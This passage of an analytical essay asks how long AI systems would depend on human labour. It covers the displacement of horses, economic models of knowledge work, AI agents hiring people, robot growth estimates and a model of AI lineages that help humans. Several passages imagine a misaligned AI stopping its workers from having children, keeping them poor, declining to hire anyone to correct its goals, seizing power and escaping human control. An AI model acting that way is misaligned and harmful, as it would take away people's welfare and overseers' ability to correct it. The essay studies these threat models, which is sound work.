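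Horse numbers fell much faster in cities than on farms. The number kept off farms fell by 89% in 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number on farms took about 40 years to fall by a similar proportion. Early tractors could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could do so came out in 1924. US farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

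A few horses stayed useful even longer. In 1956 about a third of US farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work, and most of these farms had no tractor. A farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco often could not afford one. But about two-thirds of the farms that used the animals worked them fewer than ten days that year.

The total number of farm horses and mules peaked in 1918, but the number aged three or over kept rising until 1923. This suggests that farmers began to raise fewer foals before they gave up their working animals. A grown horse is worth keeping if its work this year is worth more than its feed, whereas a foal eats for years before it does any work. An AI could apply the same reasoning to people by keeping its technicians but stopping them from having children.

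Upkeep was a large part of the problem. A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for feed, as well as pasture. Between 1880 and 1920, about 22% of harvested American cropland fed draft animals on farms, and another 5% fed those in cities and mines. The area used to feed horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. By 1944 they were also saving 760 million hours a year on looking after the animals.

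Smith thinks that space for stables in cities and the time people spent on care mattered more than feed, because food was getting cheaper. That may be true of city horses. But most horses lived on farms, where their feed took up more than a fifth of the harvested land by Olmstead and Rhode's figures, which suggests that feed mattered a great deal.

Many of the unwanted animals were slaughtered. In 1940, 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were made into animal food at inspected plants. By 1956 the figure was 49%. Csorba notes that most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

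The United States has 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, about a quarter of the number of horses and mules on farms in 1918. They are used mainly for racing, recreation and competition, which accounted for 81% of all horses in an older, higher count from US Equestrian. Most horses today are therefore kept because people enjoy them, and how well they can pull a plough matters little.

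### Where people differ from horses

Horses owned nothing, so their owners decided how to use the land that fed them. People can own land, and even shares in the machines that replace them. A person who owns a field does not have to outbid an AI to stay on it, as long as someone enforces the title.

People can also vote and rebel. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work. AI Frontiers argues that the unrest added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which began to extend the right to vote. This is only partly reassuring, because the act gave power to the middle class and left the labourers without a vote. The reform also depended on rulers having reason to fear a crowd, and an AI with its own guards and power supply might have no such reason.

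The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can learn other jobs. Tractors replaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm labour a year, equivalent to 1.72 million workers, or more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Unlike plough horses, people who left the land could look for work in factories, offices and shops. Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that 63.5% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

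One defence of human wages holds that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI will be far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. People could then specialise in the tasks where the gap is small, as with Freedonia's uneven progress. But horses could do some things that engines couldn't, such as find their own way home, live off grass and reproduce, and most horses still lost their work.

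Retraining has worked so far because machines could not do the new jobs. A tractor could replace a farm worker in 1950, but it could not do the office job he moved to. If an AI could learn each new job as soon as people invented it, and do it for less than a person needs to live on, displaced workers would have no better job to move to.

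## Which human skills stay scarce when AI can work alone

AI may take over most jobs before it can do all of them. It could run the valley's clinic, accounts and factory for years while passing the hardest problems to a few doctors and engineers. This would be one kind of intermediate equilibrium, a temporarily stable state in which AI systems run much of the economy but still gain from human work. Economists have modelled who would keep their jobs in such an economy and how that would change as AI improved.

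### Workers, solvers and an AI at one level

The most useful of these models is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025). It covers knowledge work, such as drafting contracts or designing products, but not manual work.

Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, and each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every difficulty equally likely. People solve a problem if their level exceeds its difficulty, so someone at 0.5 solves half the problems they meet. A solved problem is worth 1 unit of output and an unsolved one is worth nothing.

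People who get stuck can ask someone who knows more. Each person has time to attempt one problem per period, and answering a question takes a fraction h of that time, whether or not the helper knows the answer. A helper can therefore support

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers whose knowledge level is z. If h is 0.5, a helper at 0.9 can support four workers at 0.5, because they get stuck on two problems between them and each question takes half a period. The team solves 3.6 problems on average, while the same five people working separately would solve 2.9. Firms therefore give routine work to people who know less, called workers, and save the people who know most, called solvers, for the exceptions.

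All AI in this economy has the same level of knowledge. Firms rent computing power and turn it into AI agents, each of which can do whatever a person at that level can do. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more AI agents than people have time to work with, and that there are always more problems to attempt. Some agents therefore work alone, and renting one costs exactly the value of what it produces alone. Nobody is unemployed, because there is always another problem to work on.

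If the AI knows only as much as the pre-AI workers, the best solvers switch to supervising AI agents. The least knowledgeable people then compete with AI for routine work and have to rely on weaker helpers. If the AI knows as much as the pre-AI solvers, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can get cheap expert help, but some solvers have to go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because they can apply their knowledge to large teams of AI agents. People at exactly the AI's level always lose, because their pay falls to the cost of renting an AI agent.

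The results change if the AI can give advice but cannot work alone. Some computing power then goes unused, so advice is free. The least knowledgeable people gain most, because the AI helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do worse than they would with an AI that works alone, because they have no AI agents to supervise and the AI competes with them as an adviser.

The table shows the pay that Ide and Talamàs's equations imply with the values they used for their charts. Each question takes half a period and knowledge is spread evenly, so before AI everyone with a knowledge level below about 0.76 is a worker. Basic AI has a knowledge level of 0.425 and advanced AI a level of 0.85.

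| Person's level | No AI | Basic AI that works alone | Advanced AI that works alone | Basic AI that only advises | Advanced AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

Total output is higher when AI can work alone, but so is inequality. The most knowledgeable people can gain, but even they lose if the AI can solve every problem.

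Ide and Talamàs think studies of AI and jobs seem to disagree because AI that advises workers has different effects from AI that works alone. When a large company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, the less skilled staff improved most. But after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for low-knowledge office jobs fell while those for executives rose, which suggests that employers saw AI as a cheap substitute for junior workers.

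### More computing power than work

The assumption that problems never run out may fail in an AI-run economy, where computing power could grow much faster than the list of things worth doing. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter, uses the same model to compare outcomes with and without that assumption.

When computing power is scarce, people are worth paying because they save some of it. If computing power is plentiful and AI can work alone, AI attempts every problem and spare computing power is worth nothing. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Those who know more keep working on the problems it can't solve, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the opportunities, such as the holder of the contract to run the valley's clinic.

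If computing power is plentiful but AI cannot work alone, every problem still needs a person, perhaps to make a judgement, take responsibility or do something physical. Human time then limits how much gets done. Everyone has work and all income goes to labour, but wages are close together because deep knowledge adds little when everyone has a free and very capable AI adviser.

A small example shows how employment shrinks when AI can work alone. Suppose the valley has 25,000 people of working age, with 5,000 at each of the knowledge levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The AI attempts 100,000 problems a day and passes those it cannot solve to people, who take half a day on each.

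| AI's level | Problems passed on each day | People who know more than the AI | Problems each person at 0.9 solves per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

People lose their jobs because fewer and fewer of them can solve the problems the AI cannot. These exceptions are not in short supply, since the AI always passes on more than the remaining experts have time for. If there were only 20,000 problems a day, exceptions would run short too. An AI at 0.8 would pass on 4,000, enough work for 2,000 people.

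The last column falls because the problems the AI passes on get harder as it improves. When the AI's level is 0.2, an expert at 0.9 can solve seven out of eight of them. When the AI's level is 0.8, the same expert can solve only half. Suppose keeping an expert and the expert's family costs as much as 1.2 solved problems a day are worth. The AI then gains from keeping the expert when its level is 0.6 but loses when its level is 0.8, even though the expert still knows things the AI doesn't. A scarce skill can therefore stop covering the cost of keeping the person who has it well before AI acquires that skill.

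In this model, more computing power cannot raise the AI's level, so Restrepo's wage ceiling would not limit the experts' pay. In practice, an AI can often solve harder problems by working longer, so plentiful computing power could replace some of these experts even if the AI itself did not improve.

Garicano argues that new work could prevent this loss of jobs. Turning a vague need into a problem that AI can attempt has a cost, C, which covers describing the task, supplying data and checking the result. If C is less than the AI's level, which is also the average value of giving it a problem, firms keep creating problems until computing power is scarce again. The price of computing power then settles at the AI's level minus C. With a level of 0.8 and a cost of 0.5, the price is 0.3, and even people who know less than the AI have paid work. If C is 0.8 or more, nobody creates new problems and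 those people are unemployed. So Garicano thinks people would lose their work to machines, as horses did, only if AI can work alone, computing power exceeds the available work, and new work is expensive to define.

As with comparative advantage, people can have paid work and still not earn enough to live on. With h at 0.5, someone at level 0 who relies on the AI for help earns half the price of computing power, which is 0.15 in this example. If C were 0.78, that person would earn 0.01. The new work also doesn't have to serve people. An AI with the goal of building more factories could create tasks for that purpose, and in the model those tasks would support wages just as well as medical care would.

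### Whether AI takes the simple or the expert part of a job

Ide and Talamàs treat a job as a stream of similar problems, but most jobs combine simple and difficult tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied how pay and employment changed in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018 as machines took over some of their tasks. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall when machines took over the simple tasks, and the opposite tended to happen when they took over the expert ones.

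When software takes over part of a job, pay can rise or fall depending on how many people can do the work that remains. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving harder work that fewer people could do. Their hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tasks that had needed training, tracking and pricing, and left counting and stacking. Because many more people could do that work, their pay fell by 13% and their number grew by 175%, to 1.48 million.

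AI can raise pay for some workers in a profession and lower it for others. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson expect coding tools to raise senior programmers' pay by taking over their routine work. Writing basic code is the expert part of a junior programmer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect the same tools to lower starting pay, though more people might enter the field.

An AI deciding whom to keep would find accounting clerks individually valuable and hard to replace, and inventory clerks useful in large numbers but interchangeable. This holds only while people still have to do the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. Once AI can do the whole job, neither kind of clerk has anything left to specialise in. In chess and Go, a person working with a computer could for a short time beat either one alone, but computers soon improved so much that the person added nothing.

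People keep an advantage for longer if their strengths differ from the AI's. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models work that requires two kinds of knowledge, such as diagnosing patients and talking to them. Suppose an AI gets 90% of diagnoses and 30% of conversations right, a doctor gets 60% and 80%, and how hard patients are to diagnose is unrelated to how hard they are to talk to. The AI alone succeeds with 27% of patients. If the AI diagnoses and the doctor talks, they succeed with 72%, which includes 62% of the patients the AI would fail alone.

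If the AI's conversations improve to 50%, the doctor rescues only 49% of its failures. If its diagnoses improve to 100% instead, the doctor rescues 71%, because the remaining patients then need only good conversation. People's pay therefore falls when AI improves at skills where it is behind them, and rises when it improves at skills where it is already ahead. An AI that started behind people at everything and improved gradually would reduce labour income before it could raise it.

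This protection depends on AI remaining much better at some tasks than others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which covers more than 6,000 tasks across the US economy, describes a "rising tide" in which AI improves at a wide range of text-based work at once. If that continues, people will stay ahead of AI in fewer areas.

An AI that relied on experts would also have to train their successors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners give their labour in exchange for the practical knowledge they gain by working beside experts. Automating the beginners' tasks raises output immediately, but it can stop some beginners from working with the best experts, so the next generation learns less. Growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

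In the valley, a trainee might cost the AI more than their work is worth for ten years before becoming an expert. Keeping trainees makes sense only if the AI expects to still need human experts after that. If it expects to overtake them sooner, it has little reason to train people.

### Jobs that exist because people want a person

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them, even if a machine could do them perfectly. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch humans play. Diners may value a meal more because a chef cooked it, and a dying patient may want comfort from someone who can feel sympathy.

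Even among human buyers, a preference for human workers gives those workers limited protection. Few people would insist on a human doctor if an AI saved many more lives, and tastes can change as people get used to machines. But this preference can support many jobs as long as people have money to spend.

Customers need an income to spend that money. Suppose each mechanic in the valley earns 30 units a year from the AI, spends 20 on upkeep and pays the other 10 to a barber. The barber's upkeep is also 20, so two mechanics can support one barber. If the AI stops hiring mechanics and they have no other income, the barber loses both customers, even though they still prefer a human barber. People could go on cutting one another's hair for free, but they would not earn money that way to buy food or power from the AI.

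When AI systems are the buyers, they have no obvious reason to share this taste. Some evidence comes from models that choose products for people. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products and between academic papers based on descriptions written by either a person or a model. The models tended to choose the items that models had described. The researchers warned that AI systems might come to discriminate against people.

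The preference was large, at least in the models of that time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results and found that models chose the AI-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models did not detectably favour their own writing over that of other models, so they seem to share a general preference for AI-written text. This is bad news for human copywriters, but it is weaker evidence about human-made goods, since both descriptions were of the same product.

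AI buyers also respond strongly to price, which would hurt sellers who have to earn a living wage. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models and found them often three to ten times as sensitive as people to prices, ratings and nudges. In one test, Llama 4 Maverick's bias towards the cheaper option was 93 percentage points, and a buyer like that would rarely pay extra for a handmade chair.

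These tastes can change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference for products at the bottom of the page, which shifted sales between products. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI agents favoured items from some sources over equally suitable ones from others, and that training could create or reduce such preferences. Developers could presumably train an AI to prefer human work in the same way. That preference would protect people mainly because someone had put concern for them into the AI's goals, rather than because their skills were scarce.

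### Jobs that law or morality reserves for people

Many people think that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon, even if a machine would decide better. Some believe that only a person can be held responsible, and others believe that people owe one another judgment by an equal. People who object on these principles can keep rejecting machine judges even if machine judgments become more accurate and easier to explain than human ones, but people who want a human judge only for those two advantages should then accept a machine.

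Such rules can have large economic effects. Garicano points to radiology, where demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs in 2025, partly because unusual cases and legal liability kept a person involved in each scan. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, and by 2017 AI had beaten radiologists on some tests.

A law requiring a person in every task would stop AI from working alone, even if it could. In Garicano's model with plentiful computing power, the law would move all the income to labour. Without it, the income from problems that the AI could solve would go to the owners of the opportunities, and people who knew less than the AI would earn nothing. This law would protect workers best, but it would also give those owners the strongest reason to abolish it, because they would lose that income.

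If the AI owned the opportunities and made the rules, it would gain by abolishing the requirement for human judgement, unless its goals included respect for that judgement. A moral principle does not become false when an AI ignores it, but people can no longer earn a living from work that depends on it. The same is true of deciding what AI systems should value. Many people think humans ought to keep that task, but a misaligned AI would have a strong reason not to hire anyone to correct its goals.

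An AI might keep human judges if residents were more likely to obey them than an AI, or if foreign governments refused to trade without them. The judges' value would be instrumental, lasting only as long as disobedience or lost trade would hurt the AI more than the expense of keeping them. This might not save many jobs, because if only a judge's signature were required, one judge could approve thousands of decisions a day without reading them.

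### People as a source of different ideas

People might still be useful because they think differently from AI. In the one-level model, a person at level 0.6 can never help an AI at level 0.8, because the AI already solves everything that person can. But if the person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the person would solve 60% of the problems the AI fails on, and together they would solve 92% instead of 80%. Extra copies of the AI would add nothing if they all failed on the same problems.

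The studies of models' values and of their taste in writing suggest that today's AI systems are rather alike, and competition may keep them that way. Ide and Talamàs expect firms to run the most capable model on nearly all the available computing power, unless a weaker one needs far less of it.

But an AI could design other minds to supply variety more cheaply than people, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues. In the example, a second AI that solved 60% of the problems the first one failed would be as helpful as the person, and the first AI would keep whichever cost less. If the second AI solved the same problems as the person, keeping the person would add nothing, even if it were free. Current models are similar to one another, but this is weak evidence against the argument, because their developers were mostly trying to make them capable, and an AI that needed variety could train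 for it.

According to the book's website, doctors working with AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. The evidence is mixed, however. Ide and Talamàs cite a review of skin cancer diagnosis in which doctors and AI did better together than either did separately, so people can evidently still add something in some fields. But variety alone would protect people only if they made useful contributions that no cheaper artificial mind could match, and nobody has shown that such contributions exist.

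## Human hands, power supplies and factories

In the second kind of intermediate equilibrium, AI systems outthink people but need them to mine, build and repair things. An AI could know more than every engineer in the valley and still be unable to replace a worn bearing in the dam's turbines. Workers stay useful because they have hands and can go where the machinery is. Whether they have scarce knowledge matters less, since the AI can tell them what to do.

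The economy could reach this stage because software improves faster than machinery. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, and robots every one to four years. Companies can also copy a trained model quickly, but would need years to build a million robots.

### One chip's supply chain

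The valley's AI could not make its own chips locally. An online atlas by Globaia lists 109 stages in the physical supply chain behind AI, from raw materials to finished services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The table follows one chip through the main stages and lists the work that people still do in them as of the end of 2026.

| Stage | Who does it | Work that still takes people |
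|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and making silicon wafers | Specialised mines and wafer makers | Running and repairing equipment on site |
| Designing the chip | NVIDIA and other designers | Setting goals and checking designs that software helps to produce |
| Building lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | Assembling, installing and servicing the machines |
| Making the chip | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | Fixing machines and adjusting their settings, day and night |
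| Adding memory and packaging | A few Korean and US memory firms, and TSMC | Maintaining the production lines |
| Building and running the data centre | Server makers and cloud companies | Construction, installation and cabling |
| Supplying electricity | Power companies | Building and maintaining power stations and lines |

ASML and TSMC are especially hard to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites OECD work showing that total market shares can understate dependence on an input that has no good substitute.

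Lee thinks that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that people are there largely to fix the machines. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how long this will last. Lee's point about the last 1% of a job applies to every mine and factory in the supply chain.

Even a small chance of failure at each stage matters because the chain is so long. Suppose each of the 109 stages has a 99% chance of running for a year without people, and the chances are independent. The whole chain then has only a 33% chance (0.99^109). To raise that to about 90%, each stage would need a 99.9% chance. An AI could improve its odds by stockpiling parts or finding substitutes, but it would have to identify in advance which ones it would need.

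An AI would also need some workers more urgently than others. Without people to maintain the grid, a data centre might lose power within days or weeks, but its existing chips could run for years. An AI that planned only for the short term might protect power workers and neglect the people who make chips.

### AI systems that direct human workers

Davidson and Hadshar divide industrial expansion into three stages, beginning with "AI-directed human labour". Workers wear cameras and follow an AI's advice, as in the arrangement Cotra imagined, but here the AI also coordinates whole factories. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect output to double when average workers are brought up to the level of the best, triple when every firm is run as well as the best firms, and double again as people who have lost office jobs move into manual work. These multiply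 to a factor of 12, which they round down.

The final doubling looks optimistic, because twice as many workers sharing the same machines and building sites would normally produce less than twice as much. Davidson and Hadshar describe all these figures as uncertain.

Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure what would happen to pay. Demand for physical work could push wages up, but former office workers moving into these jobs could push them down. Pay might become more equal, because workers who follow an AI's instructions are easier to swap for one another. They warn that the extra output might come with less freedom for workers.

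AI agents can already hire people on a small scale. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, an agent can search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay for it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions tasks such as checking that a shop's address exists. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

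There is far less work than that number suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The tasks offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 workers, and had attracted 50,953 applications. Median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10. Only 37 tasks were marked "completed", and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing.

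Later evidence is similar. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) analysed 779 tasks from 31 May and found that requesters had already cancelled 404. Physical work was the site's main selling point, but only 48.5% of the tasks involved physical action. In almost a third, requesters asked workers to prove their identity. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI systems. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 tasks were labelled "human" and 72 "agent or bot", and those 72 came from only 20 account names. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a third of the tasks they studied came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that people post most of the listings.

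*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two completed jobs. An artist in Budapest paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the listing gave no reason for the task. Such jobs are weak evidence that AI needs human hands, but the number of applicants suggests that an AI with money would have little trouble finding people willing to work for it.

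Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop. *World's first AI store manager* reports that Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and acted only after a reminder.

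Headlines about an AI firing a person overstated the AI's independence. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), summarising a local news report from September, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. An earlier vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after journalists talked its AI into giving away the stock. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any purpose beyond marketing.

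The shop's AI could hire people and keep records of their lateness, but it could not reliably remember its own rules or run a profitable business. So for now, weak management limits AI-directed labour at least as much as any shortage of workers. Better models might fix that fairly quickly, since the fix requires no new machinery.

### What robots can do so far

People will keep their physical jobs as long as robots are worse or more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar put the price of a humanoid robot in 2025 at $30,000 to $150,000, and estimate that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 in total. Cotra thought companies were now making thousands or tens of thousands a year, but agreed the robots were not very useful.

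Lee attributes robots' limitations to their bodies. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a delicate object, because that takes exactly the right amount of force and their hands lack the human hand's many touch sensors. A prototype might also run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger.

The cost of a robot's work depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, an American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, or roughly $20 an hour. To match that, a $100,000 robot working at human speed would have to last 5,000 hours, or seven months of round-the-clock work, even if power and repairs were free. If it wore out in a week, it would cost about $600 an hour.

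Low wages would protect people's jobs for longer. If an AI could keep workers for $1,000 a year, the subsistence cost in Korinek and Juelfs's example, their work would cost about 50 cents an hour. The same robot would then have to last 200,000 hours, or 23 years of nonstop work, to be worth buying. An AI could therefore need human labour for a long time and still have a strong incentive to keep its workers poor.

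Lee bases his doubts about robots partly on past disappointments. After visiting a university where Starship's small delivery robots carried students' lunches, he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, which Lee attributes to reliability, repair costs and thin profit margins. He also recalls that Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

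Cotra suspects that robots' main weakness is their brains. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and people would lose their physical jobs soon after their office jobs. If Lee is right that the main weakness is their bodies, a very capable AI might need people for decades. Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and says a fast rise in the number of humanoid robots would also matter. Lee agrees that the number of robots matters and would also watch their prices and how easy they are to repair.

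### Factories that build themselves

In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots do all physical work, including building more robots. A network of mines and factories could copy itself collectively, with each factory making parts for the machines in others, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the past, adding machines without adding workers brought smaller and smaller gains, because people had to operate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots able to replace almost all skilled workers would remove this limit.

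Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of this growth in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value (their note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 of work a year, which would cover a $100,000 price in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years. Free intellectual work from AI could then halve that time.

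Both methods therefore suggest that the number of robots could double in about a year at first, although one passage in the note gives "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The physicist Damon Binder also arrives at roughly annual doubling in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview by Fin Moorhouse. He uses tables of what each industry buys from the others and assumes that labour is free. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026) objected that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection also applies to Davidson and Hadshar, because their calculation starts with robots that can already do every physical job.

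Growth would speed up as manufacturers learned to build robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, leaving aside environmental damage. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number takes about 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three, all 30 take about six years, and the first three take half of that time. An AI would depend heavily on human hands in the early years and could then stop depending on them very quickly.

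The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see build things atom by atom. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar use them as a guide to how fast physical copying could get. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Nobody has built anything close to this kind of machine, and flies do not have to manufacture computer chips, so the comparison shows only that fast physical copying is possible.

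### When AI could do without anyone

This dependence would end with what Cotra calls a "self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants they rely on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The standard is demanding because the AI systems would have to repair everything that wears out, replace scarce materials, and cope with dangers such as solar storms.

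The milestone depends on both how capable AI is and what people have built. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people still did all the maintenance, it might not be able to produce enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra doubts this gap would last long. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because they have strong reasons to do so and face little regulation.

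In a January 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% to 20%.

Much of this disagreement is about how fast the number of robots could double. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion reliable robots. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings. Davidson and Hadshar say solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years, and at that pace ten doublings would take about 20 years. If the first doubling took one year and the pace doubled after every three doublings, all ten would take a little over five years. Lee's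 estimate doesn't include the years needed to develop a good prototype, which he does not think anyone has.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too, but it could seize power much earlier and keep people working for it, by persuasion or force. It could also become less dependent on people over time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI that builds up industry in space and gradually replaces the precision parts it once had to get from Earth. Such an AI could escape human control of its supplies without fighting anyone for them.

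### Dependence and good treatment

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to test the idea and found that dependence alone is not enough to ensure kind treatment.

The model has a human population and an AI population made up of lineages, such as all the running copies of one family of AI models. Each copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or gives up a fraction c of those resources to help people. Lo and Zhao call the helpful copies "aligned". Lineages that multiply faster become more common, as in natural selection, even if the copies don't plan or care about anything.

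In each period, with probability p, a shock such as a power failure hits every copy in a lineage at once. The copies then need repairs to survive. People do some of the repairs, and the lineage may be able to do some itself.

Suppose one lineage runs a clinic for the valley's mechanics. The healthier mechanics repair machines for every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. The lineage with the clinic has fewer resources left to make copies, so its rivals outgrow it. All the lineages depend on the mechanics, but none gains by helping them unless the mechanics favour the lineages that help.

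Now suppose that people try to do this. They repair a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, where s is more than a half, and offer no other reward. The fastest-growing lineage then has this share of helpful copies:

helpful share = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + R) ÷ (2s − 1).

R is the lineage's own capacity for repair divided by people's capacity for repair. A negative result means that no copies help, and a result above 1 means that they all do. Helping works like insurance, because the lineage grows more slowly in normal times but gets more repairs after a shock. It is worth more when shocks are common or helping slows growth only a little, and less when people repair unhelpful copies by mistake or the lineage can repair itself.

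The table applies the formula to a case where each period has a 5% chance of a shock and helpful copies give up 10% of their resources.

| Lineage's repair capacity compared with people's | Helpful share if people are 100% accurate | If 90% accurate | If 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| 5% | 45% | 32% | 0% |
| 20% | 31% | 14% | 0% |
| 40% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

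With these figures, people have to be more than 74% accurate for any copies to help, even if the lineage cannot repair itself at all. Once its capacity for repair reaches about 53% of people's, even perfect accuracy is not enough.

People may die out even if some AI copies help them. In the model, helpful copies make the human population grow faster and unhelpful ones make it grow more slowly or shrink, and both effects increase as AI systems outnumber people. If a helpful copy does twice as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and people's natural growth is small by comparison, more than a third of copies must be helpful for the human population to keep growing. Only three of the table's fifteen combinations reach that level. Below it, the human population eventually falls to zero if the AI population can outgrow it without repairs by people.

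In this model, an AI population that cannot repair itself never drives humanity extinct. As the human population shrinks, people can do fewer repairs, so each shock destroys more of the AI population, and the human population then recovers. This supports part of Butler's idea, but the AI population's dependence on human repairs does not prevent repeated collapses in which most people die.

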